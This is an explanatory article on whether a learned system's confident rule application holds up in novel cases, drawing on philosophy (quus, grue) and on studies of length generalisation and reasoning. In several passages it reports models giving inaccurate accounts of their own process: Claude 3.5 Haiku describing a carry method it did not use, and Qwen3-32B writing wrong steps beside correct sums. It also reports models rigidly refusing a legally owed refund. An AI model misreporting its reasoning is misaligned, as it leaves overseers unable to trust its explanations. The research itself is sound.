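# When can a learned system's confident rule application be trusted in novel cases?

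## What does it mean for a learned system to apply a rule to a novel case?

A learned system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples. Programmers decide its general form, then an automatic procedure called training adjusts it until its outputs match the examples well. Most learned systems in wide use are neural networks. Examples include image classifiers, which label pictures, and language models, which can answer a question, write code or deal with a customer's complaint by continuing a text.

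Many of the tasks that people give learned systems are governed by rules. A rule here is a function from cases to answers that people intend to hold for every case in some stated domain. Addition is a rule about pairs of numbers, and a shop's returns policy is a rule about requests for refunds. A network gives an answer, often with a confidence, which is a number that should equal the probability that the answer is correct. Someone then has to decide whether to rely on the answer. The network's past performance is a fair guide for cases much like its training examples, but it may not be for cases unlike them because of how the network produces its answers.

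### How a trained network produces an answer

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters. Large language models have billions of them. Write f_θ(x) for the output on input x when the parameters have the values θ. Training takes n examples, each an input x_i with its right answer y_i, and searches for values that make the average error small:

θ̂ = argmin_θ (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

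Here L measures how far an output is from the right answer. In the first and longest stage of a language model's training, the right answer is the next token (a word or piece of a word) in some existing text. This expression contains no rule. If parameters that encode column addition make the error small, training may find them, but it may also find parameters that encode something else and do equally well on the examples. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the strategies a model learns this way are inscrutable even to its developers.

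After training, the parameters stay fixed. To answer, the computer runs the new input through the system's layers in a single pass. A language model's pass produces a score for every possible next token; the program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs another pass. The output may well be correct under the rule, but the system has no stored statement of the rule to refer to, and no step proves that the output follows from one. The system performs much the same operations on an easy sum as on one far beyond its ability, and it produces an answer in both cases.

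Anthropic traced what happens when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. One path through the network produced a rough estimate of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked how it got 95, the model's reply described the method taught in school, carrying the 1.

### Direct answers, written steps and programs

A system applies a rule directly when it gives the rule's answer without writing out or checking the steps that lead to it. It could instead write out the steps or run a program that performs them.

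*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) uses products like 7 × 26 to show how writing out intermediate steps changes what a system needs to have learned. A system that answers at once may need to have learned the whole table of one-digit by two-digit products. A system that writes 7 × 2 = 14, 14 × 10 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182 needs only single-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition, and its training may have covered all of those.

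A model can also do only a limited amount of computation in one pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates an upper bound on the longest chain of elementary operations that Google's Gemma 3 models can perform between one token and the next. For the largest model, the bound is 11,662 operations at the maximum text length. A computation too long for one pass has to go through the text the model writes, with each token fed back as input for further passes. When researchers in 2022 prompted a language model to write intermediate steps, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 16% to 47%, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

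It is harder to establish what a model does when it doesn't write out its steps. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) revisits an experiment by Kudo and colleagues with small problems in which the value of one letter, b, leads to the value of another, a. Kudo and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a value off the network's internal state. The probe recovered b 50.5% of the time before the model began to write, compared with 95–100% for values during the writing. Yet Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, solved 69% of 12,000 such problems without writing any steps. It must have either worked out b internally or found a shortcut around it, and a correct answer doesn't show which.

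A learned system's written steps don't guarantee that it followed the rule, because the same system writes them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports that step-by-step answers degrade sharply when the task, length or format departs from the training examples. Even when an answer is correct, the written steps may not have produced it. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, gave models an explicit digit-by-digit procedure for addition and asked them to write down every intermediate state. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it wrote the correct sequence of states for only 24 of those 90. It must have reached the other 66 correct sums at least partly by some means other than the procedure it was given.

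A program differs in kind from a learned system. In the tests of *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), the model writes a request containing an arithmetic expression, a separate calculator evaluates it, and the result is added to the text. The calculator does apply the rule, and only the choice of what to send it and how to use the result is still learned. This removes most of the difficulty for arithmetic but very little for a returns policy. A program can easily check whether a form field says "original condition", but someone or something still has to decide what to enter there.

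### A long sum and a torn shirt

Barman and colleagues trained Lucie-7B, a small open language model, on 50,000 sums of numbers with up to 30 digits and had it answer directly. It gave exactly the right answer to 98.6% of new sums within that range, but to only 13.6% of sums with 31- or 32-digit numbers and 2.3% with 33- or 34-digit numbers. Nobody would add long numbers this way in practice, but the example is useful because the right answer is never in doubt and the same rule applies to 33 digits as to 30, with barely more work. Barman and colleagues caution that the test mixes two abilities, representing a longer numeral and carrying out the procedure on it, and that their measurements do not fully separate them.

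The other case comes from *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025). A shirt company accepts returns only if the shirt is in its original condition. A customer asks to return a shirt that fails this condition because it arrived torn. Of the people asked, 72.7% would process the return, mostly because the damage was not the customer's fault. Language models from 2024 and 2025 mostly refused, although this was one of the scenarios in which they made exceptions most often. DiSorbo and colleagues took the first word of each reply, "yes" or "no", as the decision, so for models that do no reasoning beforehand this is direct application. Asking GPT-4o-mini for written reasoning helped only a little, reducing the average gap between its refusal rates and the human ones across ten scenarios from 45.3 percentage points to 40.6.

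Popular opinion does not make an answer right, but in this case the law limits the company's policy, even if the company wants it enforced to the letter. According to the government's guidance page *Accepting returns and giving refunds*, British law requires a shop to give a full refund for a faulty item and forbids it to restrict that right. There are exceptions, such as when the customer knew of the fault when buying.

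### The training distribution

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training cases came. It consists of p(x), the probability of each input x, and p(y|x), the probability that y is the right answer when the input is x. For example, p(x) covers how often sums of a certain length turn up, or requests from customers with torn shirts. For a sum, p(y|x) assigns all the probability to one answer, but for a request under a vague policy it may divide the probability among several. In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) built 40 return requests around unclear points in Amazon's policy, such as what counts as "unused", and found that four models resolved identical requests differently. Human annotators who judged ten of the requests also disagreed substantially.

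Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it is used on. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) divides it into covariate shift and concept shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the distribution of correct outputs for a given input, p(y|x), does not, as when a network trained on short sums is given long ones. In concept shift, the correct outputs for a given input change, as when a shop rewrites its policy and the same request now requires a different reply.

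This division is not clean for inputs that training never produces. By definition p(y|x) = p(x, y) / p(x), and for such inputs both quantities on the right are zero. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) makes the general point that the usual measure of change in p(y|x) is not well defined where training and use cover different inputs. We therefore know from arithmetic, not from the training data, that the right answer "stays the same" for a 33-digit sum.

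### Three ways for a case to be new

A case is novel if cases of its kind are absent from the training distribution or very rare in it. Being new to the system is not enough. For example, Lucie-7B trained on 50,000 of the about 10^60 pairs of numbers with up to 30 digits, so practically every sum in its test was new to it. It still got nearly all of them right when the numbers were of a familiar length.

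A case can be novel because the input is unfamiliar, even if applying the rule is otherwise straightforward. "XII + VII" is an easy sum, but a network trained only on Arabic numerals may be unable to interpret the symbols. Similarly, a system may not understand a customer who writes in a rare dialect to return an unworn shirt in its wrapping, although the return policy plainly covers her request.

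A case can also be new in its size or in how it combines its parts, even if every part is familiar. The 33-digit sum uses plain digits, and addition has no exceptions. In the shop, a similar case might be an order of sixty shirts, some pristine and some worn, where the system must apply the policy to each. Researchers often draw the boundary between familiar and novel cases by length alone. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), for example, trains on sequences shorter than 20 and counts those of 20 or longer as outside the distribution. The actual boundary depends on everything in training, including related tasks. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), networks trained only on addition (with the digits in reverse order) struggled beyond the training length, but networks also trained on longer examples of related tasks could go further.

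A case can also be novel because an exception to the rule applies. The customer with the torn shirt writes a short message in everyday English about a single item, but the answer the policy normally yields is wrong, at least under British law. If she mentions that the shirt arrived torn, this is still covariate shift, because the input contains the deciding fact and such inputs were merely rare in training. If she leaves it out, her message may be identical to one from somebody who tore the shirt himself, and no system could answer both correctly without asking how the shirt was torn.

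### What trust has to cover

Whether to trust a confident answer in a novel case comes down to three questions:

1. Has the system learned the intended rule, over a domain that includes this case?
2. Does anything in this case defeat the rule?
3. Would the confidence fall if either answer were unfavourable?

Lucie-7B fails at 33 digits because it has not learned to add numbers that long, even though the rules of addition still apply to them. With the shirt, a system could have learned the policy perfectly and still go wrong, because the tear on arrival is a defeater, a fact that removes the support for the usual conclusion. Treating every unusual detail as a defeater would also cause errors. *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of how well models apply written content policies, found models that kept their initial judgment when an exception applied, and also models that applied an exception because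 one phrase resembled it, even though the context ruled it out.

Suppose a network reports 97% confidence in its answer to a 33-digit sum. The same formula produces both the answer and the confidence figure, and the figure is informative only if it would have been lower for a sum the network was going to get wrong. If that is reliably true, a user can trust high figures without knowing what rule the network learned, which makes confidence an attractive shortcut.

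Developers usually support a claim of reliability with accuracy on held-out cases, meaning cases from the training distribution that they kept out of training. A high score there is worth having, since it rules out a system that merely memorised its examples. But it is an average weighted by p(x). If novel cases make up a fraction ε of the distribution, then

accuracy = (1 − ε) × (accuracy on familiar cases) + ε × (accuracy on novel cases)

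and when ε is tiny the last term hardly matters, whatever its value. For sums longer than any in training ε is zero, which is how 98.6% and 2.3% can both be true of one network. Nor do similar scores mean that two systems have learned a rule equally well. Barman and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved 91.6% and 90.2% of a set of word problems directly. They then had each model write a general formula for a matching problem and apply its own formula to the new numbers, and the scores were 86.9% and 72.0%.

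Average accuracy hides failures on rare exceptions in the same way. Suppose one in a thousand of a shop's return requests concerns a shirt that arrived torn, and a system wrongly refuses all of those but handles every other request correctly. Its held-out accuracy is 99.9%. If it also reports 99.9% confidence in every answer, its calibration, the agreement between confidence and the frequency of being right, is perfect, even though it is 99.9% confident in every wrong refusal.

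## Can a finite set of examples settle which rule was learned?

A network that adds numbers correctly up to some size and does something else with larger ones will pass every test below that size. Two puzzles from philosophy show why examples alone, however many, cannot rule out this possibility.

### Quus and grue

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke considers someone who has done many sums, all with numbers below 57. When she meets 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic asks how she knows that this answer fits what she has always meant by "plus". Perhaps she meant quus:

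x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

If she meant quus, she should now answer 5. The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 make 125. He asks what made her word "plus" mean addition rather than quus, since her past answers fit both. She can't answer him by saying that adding means counting two heaps together, because she has only ever counted small heaps, and the sceptic can give "count" an equally odd reading.

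Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) defines a thing as grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses imply different colours for every emerald first examined after that date.

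Goodman's puzzle is about evidence. Both hypotheses have a clear meaning and the next emeralds will show which is right, but it is hard to justify preferring one beforehand. Kripke's puzzle is about meaning, because his sceptic denies that there is any fact about which rule a person means, so evidence could not settle it. Both puzzles apply to a network. During training, a set of short sums supports addition and countless quus-like functions equally. After training, the question is what makes the network an adder that sometimes makes mistakes rather than a flawless calculator of some other function.

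Someone deciding whether to trust the network can set the second question aside. She wants addition, so addition is the standard, whatever the network "means". She still doesn't know whether the network will add correctly on sums nobody has tried.

### Four replies, tried on a network

An obvious reply to the sceptic is that the woman meant addition if she was disposed to answer 125. This reply suits networks unusually well, because a network's parameters fix its output for every input, and anyone can run it to see the output. But Kripke objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes, and so are networks. Lucie-7B, from the previous section, added numbers of up to 30 digits almost perfectly but almost never added 33-digit numbers correctly. If its dispositions define its rule, then the rule differs from addition somewhere past 30 digits, and Lucie-7B has never made an error. Its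 output for an untried sum is already fixed, but the reply offers no way to learn that output except by trying the sum. Barman and colleagues similarly argue that even if a network estimates probabilities very well on its training distribution, this gives no reason to think that an unbounded range of new cases will follow the same distribution.

Another reply is that addition is simpler than quus, and that a learner should prefer the simplest rule that fits. Goodman's answer is that which rule is simpler depends on the vocabulary. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green". A network has something like a vocabulary in the functions that its architecture represents easily, but these need not be the ones that we find simple. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He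 and Wu, 2027) cites earlier work on networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. Outside their training data, such networks become linear in every direction. If one learns the squares of numbers between −1 and 1, it will follow the curve in that range and then continue in a straight line, which is simple but wrong, because the true curve keeps bending upwards.

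Simplicity is one example of an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some rules over others before seeing any data. A learner needs some such bias to choose between rules that fit the examples equally well, but it is difficult to supply the right one. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, can in principle carry out any computable procedure, but as Barman and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that they can learn to follow new rules. Barman and colleagues also examined six published ways of biasing networks towards addition. Many extended the range of input lengths that a network could handle, some considerably, but accuracy still collapsed beyond that range.

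Kripke himself held that an individual's history does not settle the matter. In his view, an answer counts as correct if it survives correction by the community that uses the word. *Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) takes a related view, defining symbols as renderings of social norms whose meaning each user has to learn. A network could take part in such a practice to some extent. Staff at the shirt shop might overturn a refusal, and developers might add the case to the next round of training. But each correction is only one more example, and it comes after the mistake. Barman and colleagues note that a model under test doesn't receive even these corrections, because a benchmark is a fixed set of past judgements. We can learn from the community's practice that the customer with the torn shirt should get her refund, but that doesn't make the network give her one.

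### Many networks that fit the same data

Machine learning has its own version of the problem. In a large network, a great many different parameter values θ do equally well on the training examples. Consider all the values that fit every example exactly:

Θ = {θ : f_θ(x_i) = y_i for i = 1, …, n}

Any two members of Θ agree on the n training examples by definition, but they may disagree on any other input. Chance factors, such as the random starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples, can affect which member training finds.

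D'Amour and colleagues called this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained image classifiers repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices. The classifiers had almost the same accuracy on held-out images, but their accuracy differed much more on some kinds of degraded image, such as pixelated ones. A system for detecting eye disease showed a similar pattern on photographs from a type of camera absent from its training data. These networks are now old, but they show that ordinary training produces quus-like alternatives that held-out accuracy doesn't tell apart.

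### Two ways to reverse a string

He and Wu propose a condition under which examples do settle the rule. Their main illustration is a learner that receives a string one symbol at a time and then has to output it backwards, so that 100 becomes 001.

One way to do this is to store each symbol under its position. The position learner stores 1 at position 1, 0 at position 2 and 0 at position 3, then looks up positions 3, 2 and 1. The counter learner instead moves a counter up one step for each symbol that arrives. To answer, it outputs the symbol it recorded the last time the counter was at its current value, moves the counter down one step and repeats. Its counter also reaches 3, but its decisions depend only on whether the current value matches an earlier one and which symbol it recorded then, not on the number 3 itself.

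A learner's *situation*, as He and Wu define it, is everything its next action depends on, and the learner *reads* what the situation contains. A quantity in the situation is a *coordinate* if it keeps taking new values as inputs grow, as positions, counts and times do. It is a *coincidence* if it only indicates whether two things are the same, so that it has the same two possible values at any input length. On this account, applying "grue" requires reading a coordinate, the date.

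Suppose the position learner correctly reverses every string of up to 40 symbols. To reverse a string of 41 symbols, it has to start by looking up position 41, which it has never done before. A twin could be identical except that it outputs the wrong symbol whenever it looks up position 41. The two learners would behave identically at every step on strings of up to 40 symbols, because neither would look up position 41, but the twin's first output on the longer string would be wrong. No set of strings of up to 40 symbols can therefore distinguish them, and the same argument works for limits of 400 or 4,000. It assumes only that the class of learners is flexible enough to include the twin, as large networks are.

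This proves that the examples don't exclude the twin rule, but it doesn't prove that training will find it. In practice, training often finds a similar rule. A small Transformer that He and Wu trained to reverse strings of up to 40 symbols made no errors at length 40 but was at chance by length 50.

The counter learner meets only finitely many situations, however long the string. If there are s possible situations and a possible actions in each, its rule is a table with s entries, and there are at most aˢ such tables. With eight situations and ten actions, the limit is a hundred million tables. Each wrong table has a shortest string on which it fails. There are finitely many wrong tables, so these shortest strings have a maximum length, which He and Wu call N_teach. A learner of this kind that is right on every string up to length N_teach can't have a wrong table, so it is right on every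 string that its memory can hold. The argument fails for the position learner because new positions keep adding new tables, and the lengths have no maximum.

### How many examples are enough

N_teach must be large enough to rule out every wrong table at once, and it can be very large. He and Wu also define a smaller number, N*, for a single procedure, as the input length by which every situation that will ever arise in it has arisen. Reversing a string of 0s and 1s with a counter involves eight situations, which depend on whether the learner is receiving or answering, which symbol arrives, and which symbol it finds. All eight occur in strings of length 2, so N* = 2. Their procedure for adding binary numbers has 67 situations and N* = 9, where the length includes every symbol in the written sum.

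Column addition illustrates the idea with Kripke's numbers. Ignoring where the numbers end, suppose a learner's action in each column depends only on the two digits and whether there is a carry, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 situations. Sums of numbers below 57 don't cover them all. For example, 68 + 57 requires adding 6 and 5 with a carry, and no number below 57 has a 6 in its tens column. Sums of numbers up to 99 cover all 200 situations, and a learner that handles each one correctly can add numbers of any length.

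The guarantee at N* requires the learner to give correct answers and also to move its counters and write its records as the procedure does. If it does so on every input up to N*, it will do so on longer ones, because each correct step leads to a situation it has already met and handled correctly. A learner that gets the short answers in some other way, such as by holding a short string in its internal state and never using the counter, has no such guarantee.

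Spare capacity makes this more likely. If a procedure needs k internal states and the learner has K, then N_teach is at least ⌊K/k⌋ − 1. With k = 2 and K = 200, the bound is 99. The learner can use the extra states to count the symbols so far and change its answers once the count passes some limit, as quus departs from addition for large enough numbers.

He and Wu tested this on a machine with three counters and a small neural network that learns how to move them, what to record and what to output. The network receives the current symbol and any matching records, but never the value of a counter. They trained it on six tasks, with inputs of up to 3, 5, 10 or 20 symbols, and tested it on lengths from 41 to 500. The table shows the lowest and highest percentages of correct output symbols across three runs for four of the tasks.

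| Task | N* | Trained up to 3 | Up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 2 | 50.7–98.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Write a string twice | 3 | 50.1–51.7 | 55.7–100 | 100 | 98.6–100 |
| Add binary numbers | 9 | 25.6–37.2 | 44.1–48.8 | 72.2–83.2 | 97.5–99.1 |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 | 15 | 19.7–19.9 | 20.0–20.5 | 67.3–71.5 | 99.8–100 |

All 72 runs across the six tasks fitted inputs of the lengths they were trained on. Of the 21 runs with training inputs shorter than N*, none reached 99% on the long inputs, and the best scored 71.5%. Training on inputs as long as N* was often not enough either. Three runs trained to reverse strings of up to three symbols scored 98.2%, 97.3% and 50.7% on the long inputs, although all three had fitted the same short strings. When the training strings had up to five symbols, all three runs learned the rule, and after He and Wu gave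 the machines larger counters, each reversed a random string of a million symbols without error.

Addition gave the clearest case of a learned quus. Machines trained on sums of up to ten symbols, one more than N*, were right on those sums. When He and Wu gave them pairs of 100-bit numbers, they got 4–11% of the lowest four bits wrong and 37–49% of the bits beyond the twentieth, and they got no complete sum right. Machines trained on up to 20 symbols got at least 99.2% of the 100-bit sums exactly right. But longer training inputs didn't always help. One of the machines trained on up to 40 symbols got only 70.7% right, because it kept making a few errors at every length.

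N* is therefore more useful for explaining failures than for certifying a system. He and Wu estimated it by writing each procedure by hand, running it on random inputs of up to 60 symbols and noting when new situations stopped appearing. Someone with only a trained network and its answers can't do this, because they don't know which procedure the network uses.

### Shifting every position

It is easier to check whether a learner uses a particular coordinate. A tester can take inputs of familiar length, add the same amount to every position, and see whether any answers change. This preserves the relations between positions, so a learner that depends only on those relations will give the same answers.

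He and Wu retrained their machine with an extra input, the number of steps so far. They then took strings of 31 to 40 symbols and shifted this number by up to 460, so that a short string carried the step numbers of a string of length 500. On reversal, string duplication and a task of pushing and popping symbols on a stack, the machines had learned to ignore the step number. The shift changed at most 0.05% of their answers, and they made no errors on actual strings of length 500. On arithmetic modulo 5, the shift changed 33–55% of the answers, and accuracy at length 500 was 29–67%.

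This test can reveal a problem with long inputs before anyone has tried one, but the share of answers that change is a poor guide to the size of the problem. In one addition run, a shift changed 20% of the answers, and accuracy at length 500 was still 95%. In an arithmetic run where the machine could read its counters, a shift changed under 2% of the answers, but accuracy at length 500 was 79%. A learner can also pass the test and still read a coordinate, because a network that keeps its own count in its internal state would not react to a shift in the step number it receives from outside.

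### How far the theorem reaches

He and Wu present their result as an answer to Kripke's sceptic, but it works only if we already know that the learner reads only coincidences and has limited internal memory. They know this about their counters because they built them. Training produced only the network that controls the counters, and it didn't always succeed. Evaluating bracketed expressions and solving equations can each be done with just one counter, but none of their training runs found a way to do so.

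The reassuring half of the theorem does not cover ordinary networks. A Transformer usually has access to positions, and it compares items by degree of similarity, so a near match still has some influence. These graded matches carry information about distance, which is a coordinate. When He and Wu let their machine use graded matches, all 15 runs fitted the training lengths, but at length 500 accuracy on the tasks that require memory fell to between 48% and 71%.

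Even for a machine that satisfies the condition, "every length" means every length that its memory can hold. The standard counters return to their starting point after L = 2,310 steps, so on longer runs the machine cannot distinguish moments L steps apart. For reversing a random string of n > L bits, the theory predicts an accuracy of (L + ½(n − L))/n, which is 75% when n = 2L. The measured accuracies were close to the predictions.

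The work is a preprint, and a short program can compute the right answer to each of its formal tasks. Its novel cases differ from the training cases only in length, with familiar symbols and no exceptions to the rule. The shirt shop has a different problem. If no training request concerned a shirt that arrived torn, another system could make the same decision on every training request and the opposite decision on the torn shirt. No number of additional ordinary requests would distinguish the two systems.

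## How far do learned rules carry to larger or recombined cases?

He and Wu could predict where their machines would fail because they had built them. Researchers have to test an ordinary network to find out where it will fail. They keep the rule fixed, change only the case, and check whether the answers stay right.

### Early tests with changed commands and numbers

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced SCAN, a test in which a network must translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The networks of the time were nearly perfect on a random sample of held-out commands, but the best got only about 21% right when commands required longer sequences than any in training. In *Least-to-Most Prompting* (2022), Zhou and colleagues prompted a language model to break each command into parts first, and it got 99.7% right on the commands that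 required these longer sequences.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Most models of that year lost some accuracy when the researchers changed only the names and numbers, and adding an irrelevant remark lowered their accuracy by up to 65%.

A very short problem can produce the same effect. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one. A 2023 version of GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another, although no number was above seven. The models handled easier questions about the same family consistently, so they could read the problem and do the sums.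 Reasoning models from 2024 and 2025, which write out long reasoning before they answer, did much better, but their accuracy still fluctuated. When Nezhurina and colleagues trained a small model on problems of this type, its accuracy rose from zero to a high level. A high score may therefore mean only that the test, or something very like it, was in the training data.

### Word problems with larger numbers

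Barman and colleagues tried to separate finding a rule from applying it. They paired 214 GSM8K problems with new problems that had a different story and different numbers but the same solution. One original problem is about a woman who gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. Its partner is about a laboratory that makes ceramic blanks. Each model had to solve the new problem directly, write a general formula for the original, which is (a − b − c)d in the egg problem, and then use its own formula to solve the new problem.

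In the study mentioned in the first section, Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, was almost as accurate using its formula (86.9%) as solving the problems directly (91.6%), so it had little trouble with a new story when the numbers were ordinary. The researchers then enlarged the quantities until the largest in each problem had 13 digits. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell to 43.5% using its formula and 36.4% solving directly. Llama-3.1-70B, from 2024, fell from 59.3% to 2.3% on the formula task.

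Errors in arithmetic explain most of this drop. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems (89%) in both conditions. It computed the right answer from 181 of those formulas with ordinary numbers, but from only 90 with the large numbers. Barman and colleagues gave the model no calculator, switched off its reasoning mode, and accepted only exact answers. The rule for the word problem carried over well to 13-digit numbers, even though the model often got the arithmetic wrong.

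Qwen3-8B solved 90.0% of 190 one-step addition and subtraction problems, but when letters replaced the numbers, it gave the expected formula for only 64.7%. This drop is hard to interpret because the scoring required an exact match, so an equivalent formula could count as wrong. Several smaller models, given five worked examples, did at least as well with letters as with numbers.

### Right sums from wrong steps

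In the recursive addition experiment from the first section, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 of 100 with 35-digit numbers, although a longer sum needs only more repetitions and no new operation. The prompt gave the rule, which was to add the last digits of the two numbers and the carry, put the resulting digit at the front of the answer, delete the last digits and repeat until none were left. The model had to write down the remaining digits, the carry and the answer so far at every step, and then give the sum.

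Only 24 of the 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct sequence of steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, the model deleted the digits properly but put a 0 at the front of the answer every time. Its last recorded step gave 100,000, but it then wrote the correct answer, 96,460. Over all lengths up to 50 digits, only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its last step. The figure of 24 conflicts with an appendix to the paper, which reports that even lenient scoring finds no correct execution. If the appendix is right, the case against relying on the written steps is stronger.

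Taking 24 as the count, we can work out how much a correct answer reveals. Suppose that none of the ten wrong sums had correct steps. Then

share of all sums with correct steps = 24/100 = 24%

share of correct sums with correct steps = 24/90 ≈ 27%

A correct answer is good evidence that a system followed a rule when the system would rarely be right without following it. Here the model was right in 66 of the 76 cases where it didn't follow the rule, so a correct sum makes it only three percentage points more likely that the model followed the rule.

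The model did not get those 66 sums right by luck, so its other way of adding works well for five-digit numbers. But no number of correct five-digit answers can show how far that method extends, which someone would need to know before relying on the model's 35-digit sums.

How closely answers and steps agree also depends on the model and the task. Barman and colleagues posed 500 yes-or-no geometry questions, each with the rule for deciding it, and checked the derivation behind every correct answer. OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4% correctly, when guessing would have got about half right, but gave a sound derivation for only 17.6%. Qwen3-32B answered 62.0% correctly and gave a sound derivation for 61.6%. The same model's written addition was mostly wrong, so a model's steps still need checking on one task even if they were sound on another.

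### Longer routes and new combinations

Outsiders don't know exactly what most of the models in these experiments were trained on. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, avoided this problem by training small Transformers from scratch to find shortest routes on grid maps. Each model received a start and an end point and had to output the moves (north, south, east or west). It trained first on random walks over all the maps, including the test maps, so it could learn which points are neighbours, and then on shortest routes from one map only.

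On maps it had not trained on, the model found a shortest route more than 90% of the time when the route was no longer than those in training, so what it had learned was not tied to one map. On longer routes its success rate fell sharply, even on the training map.

A model might fail on long routes simply because there are more chances for error. To check this, Tong and colleagues split each long route into two parts of familiar length and asked the model for each part separately.

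| Share of routes | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both parts correct when asked separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route correct, among those with both parts correct | 81.1% | 58.9% |

The parts became only slightly harder to produce as routes grew. How often the model could produce a whole route when it could produce both parts, shown in the last row, fell more. If that figure had stayed at 81.1%, the success rate on the longest routes would have been about 71% rather than 53%. The model could still produce most of the parts it needed, but it became unreliable at continuing from one part to the next.

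Tong and colleagues raised success on 30-step routes to nearly 90% by adding a few routes of 32 or 34 steps, about 1% of the training data. Adding routes of 22 or 24 steps helped little, even in much larger numbers, and adding 80-step routes made performance worse. Adding slightly longer routes is useful to a developer who knows how long the routes will be in practice. But it works by extending the training range past 30 steps, so a 30-step route is no longer novel in length. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct routes, did not raise its best performance. Generating ten routes and keeping the shortest raised accuracy, but accuracy still declined with route length.

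The variety of the training problems mattered more for transfer to new maps than the number of solutions to each. With the same small number of training records, the model succeeded on 94% of routes when each record was a different problem and on 82% when each problem came with 32 solutions. It also needed training problems that covered most of the points on the training map, and extra pairings of the same points could not make up for missing points.

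A network may fail on a new combination even when every part of it appeared in training. In *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested networks on sums of two repeating sequences. For example, 1, 2, 3 repeated and 1, 2 repeated add up to 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 5, which then repeats. The networks did well on pairs of repeat lengths from training. Their accuracy dropped on new pairs of lengths that had each appeared in training, and also on lengths outside the training range. More data or a larger network helped with the new pairs but made little difference to the new lengths. This fits the shortest-path results, where wide coverage helped with new maps but the model still needed longer examples to handle longer paths.

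### Puzzles in which the solver has to find the rule

In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a solver sees a few small coloured grids, each paired with a transformed version, and has to work out the unstated rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a set of simpler ARC-style puzzles built around ideas such as "inside" and "above".

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three reasoning models from 2025 for both the new grid and the rule in words. OpenAI's o3, which received the grids as numbers and could run programs, got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that either didn't fit the examples or wasn't the intended one, compared with about 7% for people.

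In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the least frequent values, sorting them and returning the second smallest. This rule fits every example and produced the right grid, much as quus matches addition on small numbers. But the values are arbitrary codes for colours, so renumbering the colours could change the rule's answer.

The gap between models and people may be smaller than these figures suggest. Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids. People also saw the puzzles as pictures, not numbers, and nobody has tested whether they would use the same shortcuts as the models if given numbers. The models' stated rules are reasonable evidence of how they reached their answers, since the grid matched the rule in over 90% of the cases checked. But when each model tried 48 puzzles three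 times, its rule fell into the same class (intended, unintended or wrong) all three times for only 54–56% of the puzzles.

Accuracy can also underestimate how often a system identifies the intended rule. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but produced a correct grid for only 29.2%.

One test grid per puzzle is a weak check on which rule a solver has found. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of all grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

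If the model had the same 63.5% chance of solving every grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of puzzles (0.635¹⁰), so it does seem to find a rule that works for some puzzles. In about 70% of the puzzles, it solved some grids and failed on others. Some of these failures may be mistakes in applying the right rule, because a solver that knows the rule but makes a mistake on one grid in twenty would solve all ten only 60% of the time.

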